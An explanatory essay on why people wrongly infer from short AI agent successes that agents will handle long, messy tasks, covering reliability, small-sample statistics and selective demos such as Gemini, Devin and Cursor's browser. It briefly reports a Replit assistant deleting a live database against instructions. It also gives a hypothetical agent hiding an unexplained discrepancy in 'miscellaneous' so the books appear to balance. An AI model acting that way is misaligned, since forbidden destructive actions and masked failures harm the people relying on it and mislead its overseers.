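# Overgeneralizing from short AI agent successes to long, multi-step tasks

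## How a short success becomes confidence in a long task

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools in a loop, reading each result before it acts again. People who watch an agent do something impressive in a few minutes often expect it to also finish work that is much longer, messier and less well specified. That expectation can be right, or even too low. When it is too high, the long task usually differs from the short one in several ways at once, but the person noticed only that both looked like the same kind of work.

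### Agents, steps and runs

A plain chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent might open a file, run a command, read the error message, edit the file and run the command again, all without human involvement. Each action or decision that can go right or wrong is a step. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result. The harness is the software that gives the model the tools, memory and instructions it needs to do this. METR, an independent testing organization, keeps an updated page of measurements called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For these measurements, its staff choose a harness for each new model, adjust it to remove spurious failures, and then launch six separate runs of every task. So a report that "the agent" did something describes one model in one harness, and often only a single run.

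In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tests have had trouble keeping up. In May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its current tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours of human work, or two working days. People may overgeneralize more when an agent is strong, because a strong agent gives them more successes to generalize from.

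"Task length" can mean the number of steps the agent takes or the time a skilled human would need. METR uses human time, which it measures mostly by paying experts to do the tasks and timing them. The two measures can differ because an agent may need fewer steps than a person. For example, an agent can often write in one go code that a programmer would build up by trial and correction. This is partly why agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Neither measure is the time the agent spends running, so a claim that an agent "worked all night" is little evidence of how long the task was in either sense.

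A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

An agent's capability is what it can do on at least some attempts, while its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does so, including how bad its failures are. A single successful run shows that the agent can do the task but gives almost no evidence of how reliable it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four questions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Does the agent behave the same way when someone repeats the task? Does it still work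 when a tool times out or the user rephrases the instruction? Does its stated confidence match how often it is right? How much damage does it do when it fails?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Two thirds of the consistency component of their overall score rewards an agent for taking similar actions, and using similar amounts of time and money, from run to run, which matters more to an auditor than to someone who just wants the right answer. The score also leaves out the severity of failures, which they report separately because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. In one severe failure they cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

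### One expense claim, then the month-end accounts

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim for a hotel stay. The agent does all five steps perfectly: it reads the receipt, picks the expense category, fills in the form, attaches the image of the receipt and submits the claim.

At the end of the month, the employee asks the same agent to reconcile the firm's accounts. The agent has to compare the firm's spending record with the bank and card statements, explain every difference, and correct the record so that the accountant can close the month. The task takes 60 steps. Two receipts are missing, and one supplier appears under two names. A refund belongs to a purchase from the month before, and somebody in sales agreed over the phone to split a dinner between two budgets but never wrote it down.

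To the employee this hardly feels like a leap. The agent was good at expenses, and here are some more expenses. But anyone who hands over the job on those grounds, and then leaves the agent to it, has accepted at least six separate claims:

1. The agent would file the original claim correctly nearly every time, although the employee has watched it happen once.
2. Skill at filing claims carries over to reconciling accounts. Agents have uneven competence (people often call it "jagged"), meaning strong performance on some tasks beside weak performance on others that look no harder to people.
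3. An agent that got 5 steps right will get 60 right, or will catch and repair the ones it gets wrong, even though small chances of error build up along a chain.
4. The missing receipts and the phone call won't matter much. The hotel claim was a clean task, with a clear goal and everything needed on the page. The reconciliation is a messy task: its goals are partly unclear, context is missing, conditions change, or no automatic check can confirm success.
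5. The result will last. Next month's accounts start from this month's, and an auditor may open them in a year.
6. Since the first job needed no correction, the second needs little checking.

Any one of these can be false while the rest are true. An agent could be very good at accounting and still have no way to learn about the phone call. It could also produce correct accounts this month but leave them in a form nobody can build on.

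The belief about checking deserves particular suspicion because, if it is wrong, the employee may never find out whether the others are wrong too. The employee could follow all five steps of the short task on the screen, but hardly anyone will follow sixty. Suppose the agent cannot explain a $340 difference and posts it to "miscellaneous". The totals now agree, so the job looks done. This is a silent failure, a run that looks finished but has the wrong result.

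The reconciliation is also long in METR's sense, because its steps depend on one another. If the agent matches a payment to the wrong invoice early on, some later payment will be left without a matching invoice, and the agent will have to explain a difference that it created itself. Sixty unrelated hotel claims would be the short job done sixty times, and a mistake in one wouldn't affect the others.

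### The first-step fallacy

People made this kind of inference about computers long before AI agents existed, and one of the first to object had made it himself. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organized the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. Ten years later, *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) described the field's early success. Researchers had worked out by hand what a program would produce with little more than a dictionary that gave a few English equivalents for each Russian word, and an expert reader who made an effort could usually make good sense of the result. Researchers then quickly solved thousands of smaller problems. The problems that remained were of a different kind. For example, a physicist generally knows from the subject matter whether "slow" applies to the protons in "slow neutrons and protons", but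 no dictionary entry contains that information.

Bar-Hillel also estimated how much reading time the machine's poorer translation would add, though he admitted the calculation was very rough. A human translator needs up to two hours for a page, and the machine needs about a minute. But if a hundred scientists each take twelve minutes to read the machine's version instead of six for the human's, they spend ten extra hours reading, which outweighs the two hours saved on translation. Everyone could see the machine's speed, but the extra work fell to the readers, as it does to whoever has to sort out a bad reconciliation.

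He called the underlying mistake the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he argued that the distance from no ability to poor performance is usually much shorter than the distance from poor to correct performance. People see a machine do badly something it could not do at all last year, and assume that it only needs more time to do it well.

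Bar-Hillel's second version is closer to the employee's situation. If a computer plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, nobody can deduce that it will play the rest well. He planned to use this example at a conference in October 1967, but the day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the audience about a chess program by Richard Greenblatt that, Papert claimed, played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in public that he seemed to have been wrong. Then he went to MIT and played the program. It made its moves by the book, each within a second or so. At the tenth move, bored, he chose something that no chess expert would have recommended. The program ran for about a minute and a half and made a blunder that all but ended the game. Its good opening moves were evidence about how it played positions in the book, but Bar-Hillel's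 tenth move had created a position that wasn't in it.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that the whole field showed the same pattern of early, dramatic success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulty. One of his examples was Herbert Gelernter's 1959 geometry program, which proved some elementary theorems. A year later, Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would still dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. By 1963 they were not. Dreyfus remarked that if any movement toward the goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The pattern was less universal than he made it sound, since he conceded that one of his four areas, pattern recognition, had never had an easy early success.

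Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both claimed more than their argument supported. Bar-Hillel called the complete automation of translation "wholly utopian". Dreyfus thought that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and noted that no chess program could play even at amateur level. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) counts translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Dreyfus (2012) later argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that limited early success is no valid basis for predicting ultimate success, because a serious unseen problem may lie ahead. That seems right, but such a problem may also be solved, and knowing about the fallacy doesn't help predict which problems will be.

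Two kinds of prediction are easily confused in this history. The first is about what a field will achieve over decades, such as whether machines will ever translate or play master chess. The second is about whether a particular program that opened a game well will play the rest of it well. The pessimists did badly on the first kind. On the second, Bar-Hillel's tenth move was a fair test and the program failed it, regardless of what chess computers did thirty years later. The employee with accounts due on Friday needs the second kind of prediction, because a better agent next spring will come too late to help.

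### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) gives the most useful account of why a short success so easily leads to confidence in a long task. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* distinguishes performance, which is doing a particular thing well, from competence, the broader ability we normally infer from it. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) includes confusing the two among its seven sins. In the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from it, Brooks first observes that we use cues from how a person does one task to estimate how well they would do others.

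Inferring wider ability from one success is a good rule with people. A new bookkeeper who files a claim flawlessly almost certainly knows what a receipt is for, has some idea why the categories exist, and will ask if a receipt goes missing. Human abilities occur in familiar combinations, so an employer can learn a lot from a small sample. The rule is less reliable for a machine whose abilities are combined differently. Brooks's example was image-labeling software of about 2014, which could correctly label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that could also point to the baby and see at once that a collage of baby parts was not a baby, but the software could do neither reliably.

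Image software has improved a lot since then, and Brooks's specific complaints have aged, but his distinction does not depend on them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) applies it to humanoid robots that dance and turn somersaults. He writes that they perform on hard surfaces, with routines their makers have optimized for exactly those floors and walls, and that they cannot wander through an unfamiliar house with a towel on the floor, as a small child can. He has an interest in being right because in 2018 he predicted slow progress, though he admits he did not foresee that large language models would be the next big thing.

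Mitchell gathered the older warnings into four fallacies. One is the first-step fallacy, which she describes as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Another is the belief that whatever is easy for people must be easy for machines. She argues that we underestimate how hard such tasks are because we are largely unaware of how complex our own thinking is. This could mislead an employee who does the reconciliation. If asked what makes it hard, they would probably mention the tedium of sixty steps and be less likely to mention realizing that two supplier names belong to one firm, because that doesn't feel like work to them.

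A third fallacy is inferring a program's abilities from names. Mitchell takes it from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who labeled the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then half believed the label. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends the point to tests, since beating people on a "reading comprehension" dataset shows only that a program does better on that dataset. Selling software as an "accounting agent" encourages the same mistake. Her remaining fallacy, that intelligence is entirely in the brain and doesn't depend on the body, is less relevant to agents that work inside a computer.

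Mitchell wrote in 2021, before the current generation of agents, and she opened with the driverless cars that companies had promised for 2020 but not delivered. Some have since arrived. Brooks reports that by January 2026 the Google-owned company Waymo was running a robot taxi service in American cities. On December 20, 2025, the power failed across much of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for a human to confirm what to do, and with so many lights out, the requests came in faster than people could answer them, leaving stationary taxis blocking intersections. Waymo later explained that the procedure had worked well in smaller outages.

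## What a demonstration shows, and how demonstrations are selected

A little arithmetic shows how weak a guide the employee's one correct expense claim is to the agent's success rate.

### From one success to a success rate

Suppose an agent fails a task with probability f on each run, and one run doesn't affect the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for f:

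(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent succeeds in all n independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n successes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. This approximation is called the rule of three. The exact limit is the value of f that solves (1 − f)^n = 0.05, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small.

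| Clean runs in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The employee's single observation can't rule out an agent that fails 19 times in 20. Even ten runs without an error, which would satisfy most people, are compatible with an agent that gets one claim in four wrong.

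The limit is a worst case, and the best guess is more favorable. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after s successes in n runs, the chance of success on the next run is (s + 1)/(n + 2), if every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. One success raises that estimate from 50% to 67%, and ten successes in ten runs raise it to 92%. The best guess is enough for someone who will check each claim anyway, but anyone who plans to stop checking needs the worst case. Both numbers apply only to runs like the ones observed, so ten successes with receipts from the same hotel chain are little evidence that an agent can handle a crumpled taxi receipt.

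Even people with statistical training misjudge small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked people at two psychology meetings to imagine they had tested 20 subjects and found a statistically significant effect, with a z-score of 2.23. They then asked how likely another 10 subjects, analyzed separately, were to produce a significant result on a slightly easier test, which required a z-score of 1.64. The median answer was 85%. If the effect is exactly as strong as the first experiment suggested, the right answer is a little under one half, because halving the sample lowers the expected z-score to about 1.58.

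The psychologists named this error the law of small numbers, after the law of large numbers, which guarantees that large samples resemble the population they come from. People expect the same of small samples. Tversky and Kahneman, quoted in Effectiviology's *The Law of Small Numbers*, add that people who hold this belief rarely attribute a surprising result to chance, because they find a cause for it. If an agent succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, for example, its user may blame Tuesday's prompt and keep Monday's opinion of the agent. People can also make the opposite error with large samples. In experiments that paid people for accuracy, *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) found that participants expected too much regularity from short runs of coin flips and too little from large samples. This suggests that people may trust one impressive run too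 much and a long record too little.

### Choosing which runs to show

The employee at least saw whatever happened. Someone who watches a published video sees what its maker chose to publish. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the maker records n takes, the chance of at least one good take is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 30% success rate and ten takes, this is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 40% chance of producing a good video in ten takes, and a 92% chance in fifty. (Researchers use the same quantity as a test score, called pass@k.)

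Laplace's assumption also shows how much a viewer should discount the video. It puts the viewer's estimate of the success rate at 50% before watching. That estimate should rise to 67% if the video is the only take, but only to 54% if it is the best of ten, because almost any agent that works at all would produce one good take in ten. A viewer who thinks one take and ten takes are equally likely should settle at about 59%. So a video with an unknown number of takes can show that the agent is able to succeed, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often it does.

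Demonstrations can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a thousand people each ask an agent once to do something it manages 5% of the time. About fifty will succeed, and they are the ones with something to post. Each video honestly records a first attempt, but someone who sees several of them will greatly overestimate the agent's success rate. Agent makers also select tasks. A company that tries twenty jobs and films the three that worked has selected just as heavily as one that films the same job many times and shows only the successes.

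Edits and human help make a demonstration even weaker evidence, because the video may not show a single unaided run. If an agent gets each of a task's five stages right half the time, it will complete all five in about 3% of runs. But someone who can reshoot each stage separately will need only two takes per stage on average, and the edited video will look like one flawless run. If a person corrected the agent along the way, the video shows what the two can do together. No formula can correct for edits or human help, and a viewer who can't rule them out should treat the video as evidence about the separate pieces it contains.

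### Tesla's drive and Google's duck

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving through California with a person in the driver's seat who, according to the caption, was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted it as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". Details of how Tesla made the video appeared in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2023), which described testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. He said that the car followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. He also said that the video did not show what a production car could do at the time, and that it was meant to portray what was possible to build into the system.

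Google's case is better documented because the company published the real prompts. In December 2023 it introduced Gemini with a video in which the model appeared to watch a person's hands and comment on them. According to TechCrunch, the video reached a million views in about a day. In one scene, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), the accompanying Google post, shows that staff actually gave Gemini still images and typed text. Shown the fist alone, the model described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game only after staff put all three gestures in one image and added the hint "it's a game".

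Other scenes had similar help. In the video, someone asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order. The written prompt also told Gemini to consider the distance from the sun. For a game that involved tracking a ball under shuffled cups, the staff first gave the model two worked examples. Chen admitted the model sometimes made mistakes when they swapped two empty cups.

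Google defended the video. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reported that Hsiao called it "completely real", though the company had shortened parts. The defense had some merit, since Gemini had produced the answers and the video's description disclosed the shortening and linked to Chen's post. But TechCrunch pointed out that viewers had to click "more" to find the link, and that recognizing a game from silent movement is a different ability from recognizing it in a picture with a hint. The second objection is stronger because a viewer who knew about every cut would still have been wrong about what Gemini had been given.

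The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately depicted Gemini's performance and speed. Google then agreed to unlist the video, so people can now find it only alongside the explanation. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) states that the division never ruled on the merits.

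Government agencies have also pursued exaggerated claims. The US Department of Justice began a criminal investigation in 2021 into Tesla's claims that its cars can drive themselves. According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2024), the Federal Trade Commission has warned advertisers that they must be able to support their claims about AI and must disclose material limitations. The commission recently challenged marketing services sold as AI-powered, alleging that they did not run on AI, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). Both cases concerned whether the product worked as advertised at all. Because everything in an unedited recording of the best run in ten really happened, such a recording would be harder to challenge.

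### Devin's launch and twenty real tasks

In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced its AI agent Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, where Wu (2024) wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks requiring "thousands of decisions". Videos showed it fixing bugs, building a website and completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. One critic replied in a video that the Upwork customer had asked for setup instructions rather than code. The critic also said that some of the errors Devin fixed were in files that weren't in the original project, and that Devin had probably written those files itself.

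The same announcement included Devin's success rate on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source software. Devin solved 13.86% of the problems without help. The best earlier unassisted system had solved 1.96%, so this was a big advance, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven.

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), three engineers at the research company Answer.AI, describe giving the AI agent Devin ordinary work for a month in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Its first two jobs succeeded. It moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention, and built a tool for tracking planets while its user gave instructions by phone. The team began to imagine Devin writing documentation while they sat in meetings. Over the whole month, however, they gave it 20 tasks and counted 14 failures,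 3 inconclusive results and 3 successes, including the first two jobs.

Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to do something the hosting service Railway does not support. One engineer worked for several hours on a feature Devin had started, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. Another failure was not obvious at first. A visual theme for a web page looked fine until its user tried to change a color and found that the theme did nothing. The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

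If the three successes had fallen at random among the twenty tasks, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would have been under 2%. A more likely explanation is that people begin with tasks they expect to go well. If so, the first few trials of a new agent are a selected sample even when nobody is making a video, and they mislead the person who chose them.

Twenty tasks is also a small sample. Three successes in twenty are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. *Testing Devin* (2024), written at the AI company Liquid AI, reports a similar result from another small test, which cost $212. Devin fully completed one of ten tasks, the simplest, and partially completed another. Answer.AI's 15% is also very close to the 13.86% in Cognition's announcement, though this is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Cognition had months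 to change the product in between. Still, anyone who had relied on the announced percentage instead of the videos would have had about the right expectations.

Devin later improved. Cognition's 2025 review of its performance, published by its partner WWT, reported that the share of Devin's proposed code changes that customers accepted had doubled. In November 2026 the company launched Devin Bots, which can oversee software projects for days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026). By December, Cognition (2026) put its annualized revenue at over $1.4 billion and said that the number of Devin's changes accepted each day had risen 95% since September. These two figures measure demand rather than reliability, since the number of accepted changes can rise simply because customers assign more work. But customers don't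 usually keep paying for a tool that fails six times in seven. The 2024 videos therefore now look like a fair preview of the product, though they were a poor guide for anyone about to delegate work that year.

### The browser that kind of worked

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a large group of agents build a web browser. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". His post got more than six million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

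Lin's post included a recording of the browser but no instructions for running it. Two days later, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the published code and got 34 errors. The programmer then went back through the last 100 saved versions and found none that built cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The programmer also pointed out that Cursor had never said the browser worked. Cursor had given the amount of code and the length of the run, neither of which measures success.

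Within days Cursor added build instructions, and the independent researcher Simon Willison followed them. The browser he built showed Google's home page and his own site mostly correctly, with some obvious glitches (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Willison had recently predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought he might have been off by three years.

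Willison then interviewed Lin, and *Wilson Lin on FastRender* includes much of what the announcement had left out. Lin said that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak. The agents had switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because their own version wasn't ready. Lin had deliberately let them save code with small errors, since requiring every version to build would have slowed them all down, and this may account for much of what embedding-shapes found. Nobody could steer a run once it had started. But although the agents ran for a week without intervention, the project still involved human work, and Lin's original post mentions extensive experimentation with the agents' instructions.

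Truell had also described the part that draws web pages as "from-scratch", including its JavaScript engine. The programmer nindalf found existing packages for reading web pages and running JavaScript in the project's list of components, and concluded that the agents had mostly reused Servo, an open-source browser engine written by people. That overstated the reuse, since one of Servo's maintainers said the code was neither copied nor just wired together from parts, though the maintainer also called it a uniquely bad design. Lin said the agents had chosen some of the packages themselves because his instructions hadn't specified what they had to write on their own.

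The most useful response came from embedding-shapes, the harshest critic of the evidence, who spent three days directing a single agent to build another browser. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it displayed web pages with 20,000 lines of code and no packages beyond what the operating system provides. This confirmed that agents could build a simple browser, but it cast doubt on what Cursor had set out to demonstrate, that the job needed thousands of agents and more than a million lines of code.

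### The case for demonstrations

One genuine success proves that an agent can do a task, no matter how many other attempts fail. For some purposes, this is all that matters. For example, a bank that wants to know whether an agent could break into its network should worry about a single success, because an attacker can try again. Engineers also learn a lot from finding out where a system breaks.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he says he wanted to test what models can just barely achieve today, to help people prepare for what they will do reliably later. He chose the task because it was at the edge of the model's ability, so the result doesn't show how the model normally performs.

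The record gives this view some support. Devin's long software jobs became a product. Robot taxis arrived too, although they came from Waymo, years after Tesla's video. PPC Land (2025) reported that by mid-2025 Google had put features that interpret images and other media into its search engine and developer tools. Cursor turned its browser research into long-running agents for paying customers, according to Plushcap's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*. But people remember demonstrations that came true better than those that led nowhere, so we can't use these examples to estimate what share come true. The examples also show that a demonstration can accurately show where the technology is going and still mislead someone who buys the product the following month.

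### What to disclose

Carlini's report is a good model of disclosure. It gives the number of working sessions (nearly 2,000, over two weeks), the cost (just under $20,000) and the size of the compiler (100,000 lines). The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most standard test suites. Carlini also lists its flaws. The code it generated ran less efficiently than code from GCC, a standard compiler, with all optimizations turned off. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even in the demonstration video, GCC's tools performed the last steps of producing a program. Carlini published the compiler's code so outsiders could check it. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers and languages, examined the code and was generally impressed.

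Carlini is also open about the human help in a project described as running without active human intervention. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies that description in its title. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that kept the agents on course. When new features kept breaking old ones, he built a system that blocked such changes. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug, he devised a way to divide the work by comparing their compiler with GCC. A company that wanted the same result would need someone who could do this. Carlini does not say how many times he ran the whole project with that model, so even this careful account gives no success rate.

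A caption could give viewers most of the information they need about an ordinary agent demonstration: "Seven of ten runs succeeded, this is the third, nobody intervened, each run cost $40." It should also mention any tasks that the maker tried and dropped, because otherwise the maker could still select the tasks that went well. Seven successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 35% to 93% at 95% confidence, which rules out both an agent that almost never works and one that almost always does. At $40 a run and a 70% success rate, each success costs about $57, plus the cost of finding out which runs succeeded.

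## Generalizing from one task to another when competence is uneven

Even an honest caption reporting seven successes in ten runs describes only one task. The employee who watched an agent file an expense claim wants to know whether it can reconcile the accounts, and watching it file a hundred more claims wouldn't tell them. So the employee guesses how well it will do the second task from how well it did the first, as most of us do with a new colleague.

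### Why the habit works with people

When people judge a colleague this way, they roughly assume that the colleague has a certain level of ability, that each task has a certain difficulty, and that success is more likely when ability is higher or the task is easier. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this the ability model, and designers of standardized tests use a similar one. Under this model, success at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, because a weak performer would rarely manage it, and failure at an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Someone using it would expect a bookkeeper who can trace a refund across two months to be able to fill in a form.

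This works partly because human abilities come in familiar combinations and partly because people mostly find the same things hard. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether the same things are hard for an AI, using 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but the share of people who got a problem wrong did not predict whether ChatGPT would. The economists then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's results. These people expected it to do worse on problems that humans find harder, but their predictions fell only about half as steeply as those of another group who were judging a randomly chosen person, so they had allowed for only part of the difference between ChatGPT and people.

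Someone who reasons with the ability model will also tend to use an AI for everything or for nothing. They assume that if it beats people at one kind of work, it has more ability and should beat them at the other kind too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it both sets, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box.

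The groups were small, with just under 60 people in each, and the mistake lowered expected performance only slightly. Giving the AI all the work produced 13.2 expected successes out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best division of the work. Participants therefore had little reason to think hard about the choice, but the same is true of most people who try out an assistant at work.

People also seem to expect an AI to choose as they would, even when difficulty isn't a factor. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to humans' actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

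### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the habit a formal definition. Let f be an AI model, and let b(x | f) be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will answer question x correctly. The person then sees how the model answers a different question, x′, and arrives at a new belief about x, written b(x | x′, f). This rule for getting from an observed answer to a belief about another question is the human generalization function. The change in belief is

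Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

To measure this kind of generalizing, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, showed them an answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would lead to revisions, and showed those more often. As a result, people generalized far more often in this collection than they would have in a random sample.

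BERT also served as their model of how beliefs change. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, it identified which was which about 81% of the time. A formula based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. So people generalize in fairly consistent ways, but sometimes wrongly. For example, respondents who saw a correct calculation of an economic quantity became more confident about basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly worked out one soccer player's final position, then failed an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

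### How a better model can do worse

When people decide where to use a model, its results depend on what they believe about it as well as on its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic and calculus. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose a user has 100 math questions and two models to try.

| Type of question | Questions | Weaker model gets right | Stronger model gets right |
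|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Single-variable calculus | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does, plus 20 more. The user tests each model on one arithmetic question and one multivariable calculus question. The weaker model fails the calculus question, so the user gives it only the 60 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The stronger model passes both tests. The user reasonably concludes that it can also do single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus, and gives it all 100 questions. On the questions the user gave each model, the stronger model is 80% accurate and the weaker one is 100% accurate.

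Whether this leaves the user worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts c points, the weaker model scores 60 and the stronger one 80 − 20c. The stronger model is the worse choice when c is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That condition is easily met in medical advice or company accounts, though perhaps not in brainstorming.

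Vafa and colleagues prove that something like this is possible for any two models where one correctly answers everything the other does, provided that neither is perfect or useless. The proof doesn't show how often it happens, so they also compared eight models, using BERT's predictions of what people would believe about each. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong. It came last, with 0.379, for a user who insists on 99% confidence, a threshold that makes sense if one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones.

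That last place is weak evidence against bigger models. The top score at the 99% setting was only 0.392, from the much smaller Alpaca, and the researchers estimated the scores from just 500 pairs of questions. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. At this setting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong, so a score near 0.38 means people would have given the model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

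Overrating an AI can also do harm by changing how hard people work alongside it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show this with a mathematical model rather than an experiment. In the model, a worker divides limited effort among projects that an AI helps with. If the worker overrates the AI, each project gets too little human effort, and over some range a more capable AI lowers the combined output of worker and AI. If the worker underrates the AI, improving it still raises output, but more slowly.

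### One impression for the whole system

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, more than they expect this of a person. In January 2023, each of 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an "AI system". Workers who never saw results expected the other person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12, and the AI to beat them by 3.0.

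The rest saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates improved quickly at first and then nearly stopped improving. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

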